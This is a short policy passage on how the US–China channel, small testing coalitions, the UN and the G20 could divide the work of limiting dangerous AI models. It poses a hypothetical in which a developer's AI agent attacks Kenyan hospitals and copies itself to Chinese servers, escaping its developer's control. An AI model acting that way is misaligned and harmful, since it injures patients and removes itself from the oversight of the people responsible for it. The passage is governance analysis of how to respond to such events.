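Limiting the most dangerous models requires both the United States and China, because an agreement that leaves out either one can fail if that country releases a single such model. Sensitive testing is better suited to a small group of countries that trust one another, and they can start without waiting for China. The UN is the best place to give every government the same evidence and to discuss who pays for computers and training in poorer countries. The G20 could turn a narrow understanding between the United States and China into a promise by most large economies.

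A serious incident would probably involve several of these forums. Suppose an American developer's agent attacks hospitals in Kenya and copies itself to servers in China. The US–China channel would be the quickest way to ask for the servers to be switched off. Government testing institutes could work out how the agent escaped, and the UN panel could publish an account that Kenya's government could trust more than the developer's own. But none of these forums could order the developer to stop running the agent, so that decision would be up to the US government.
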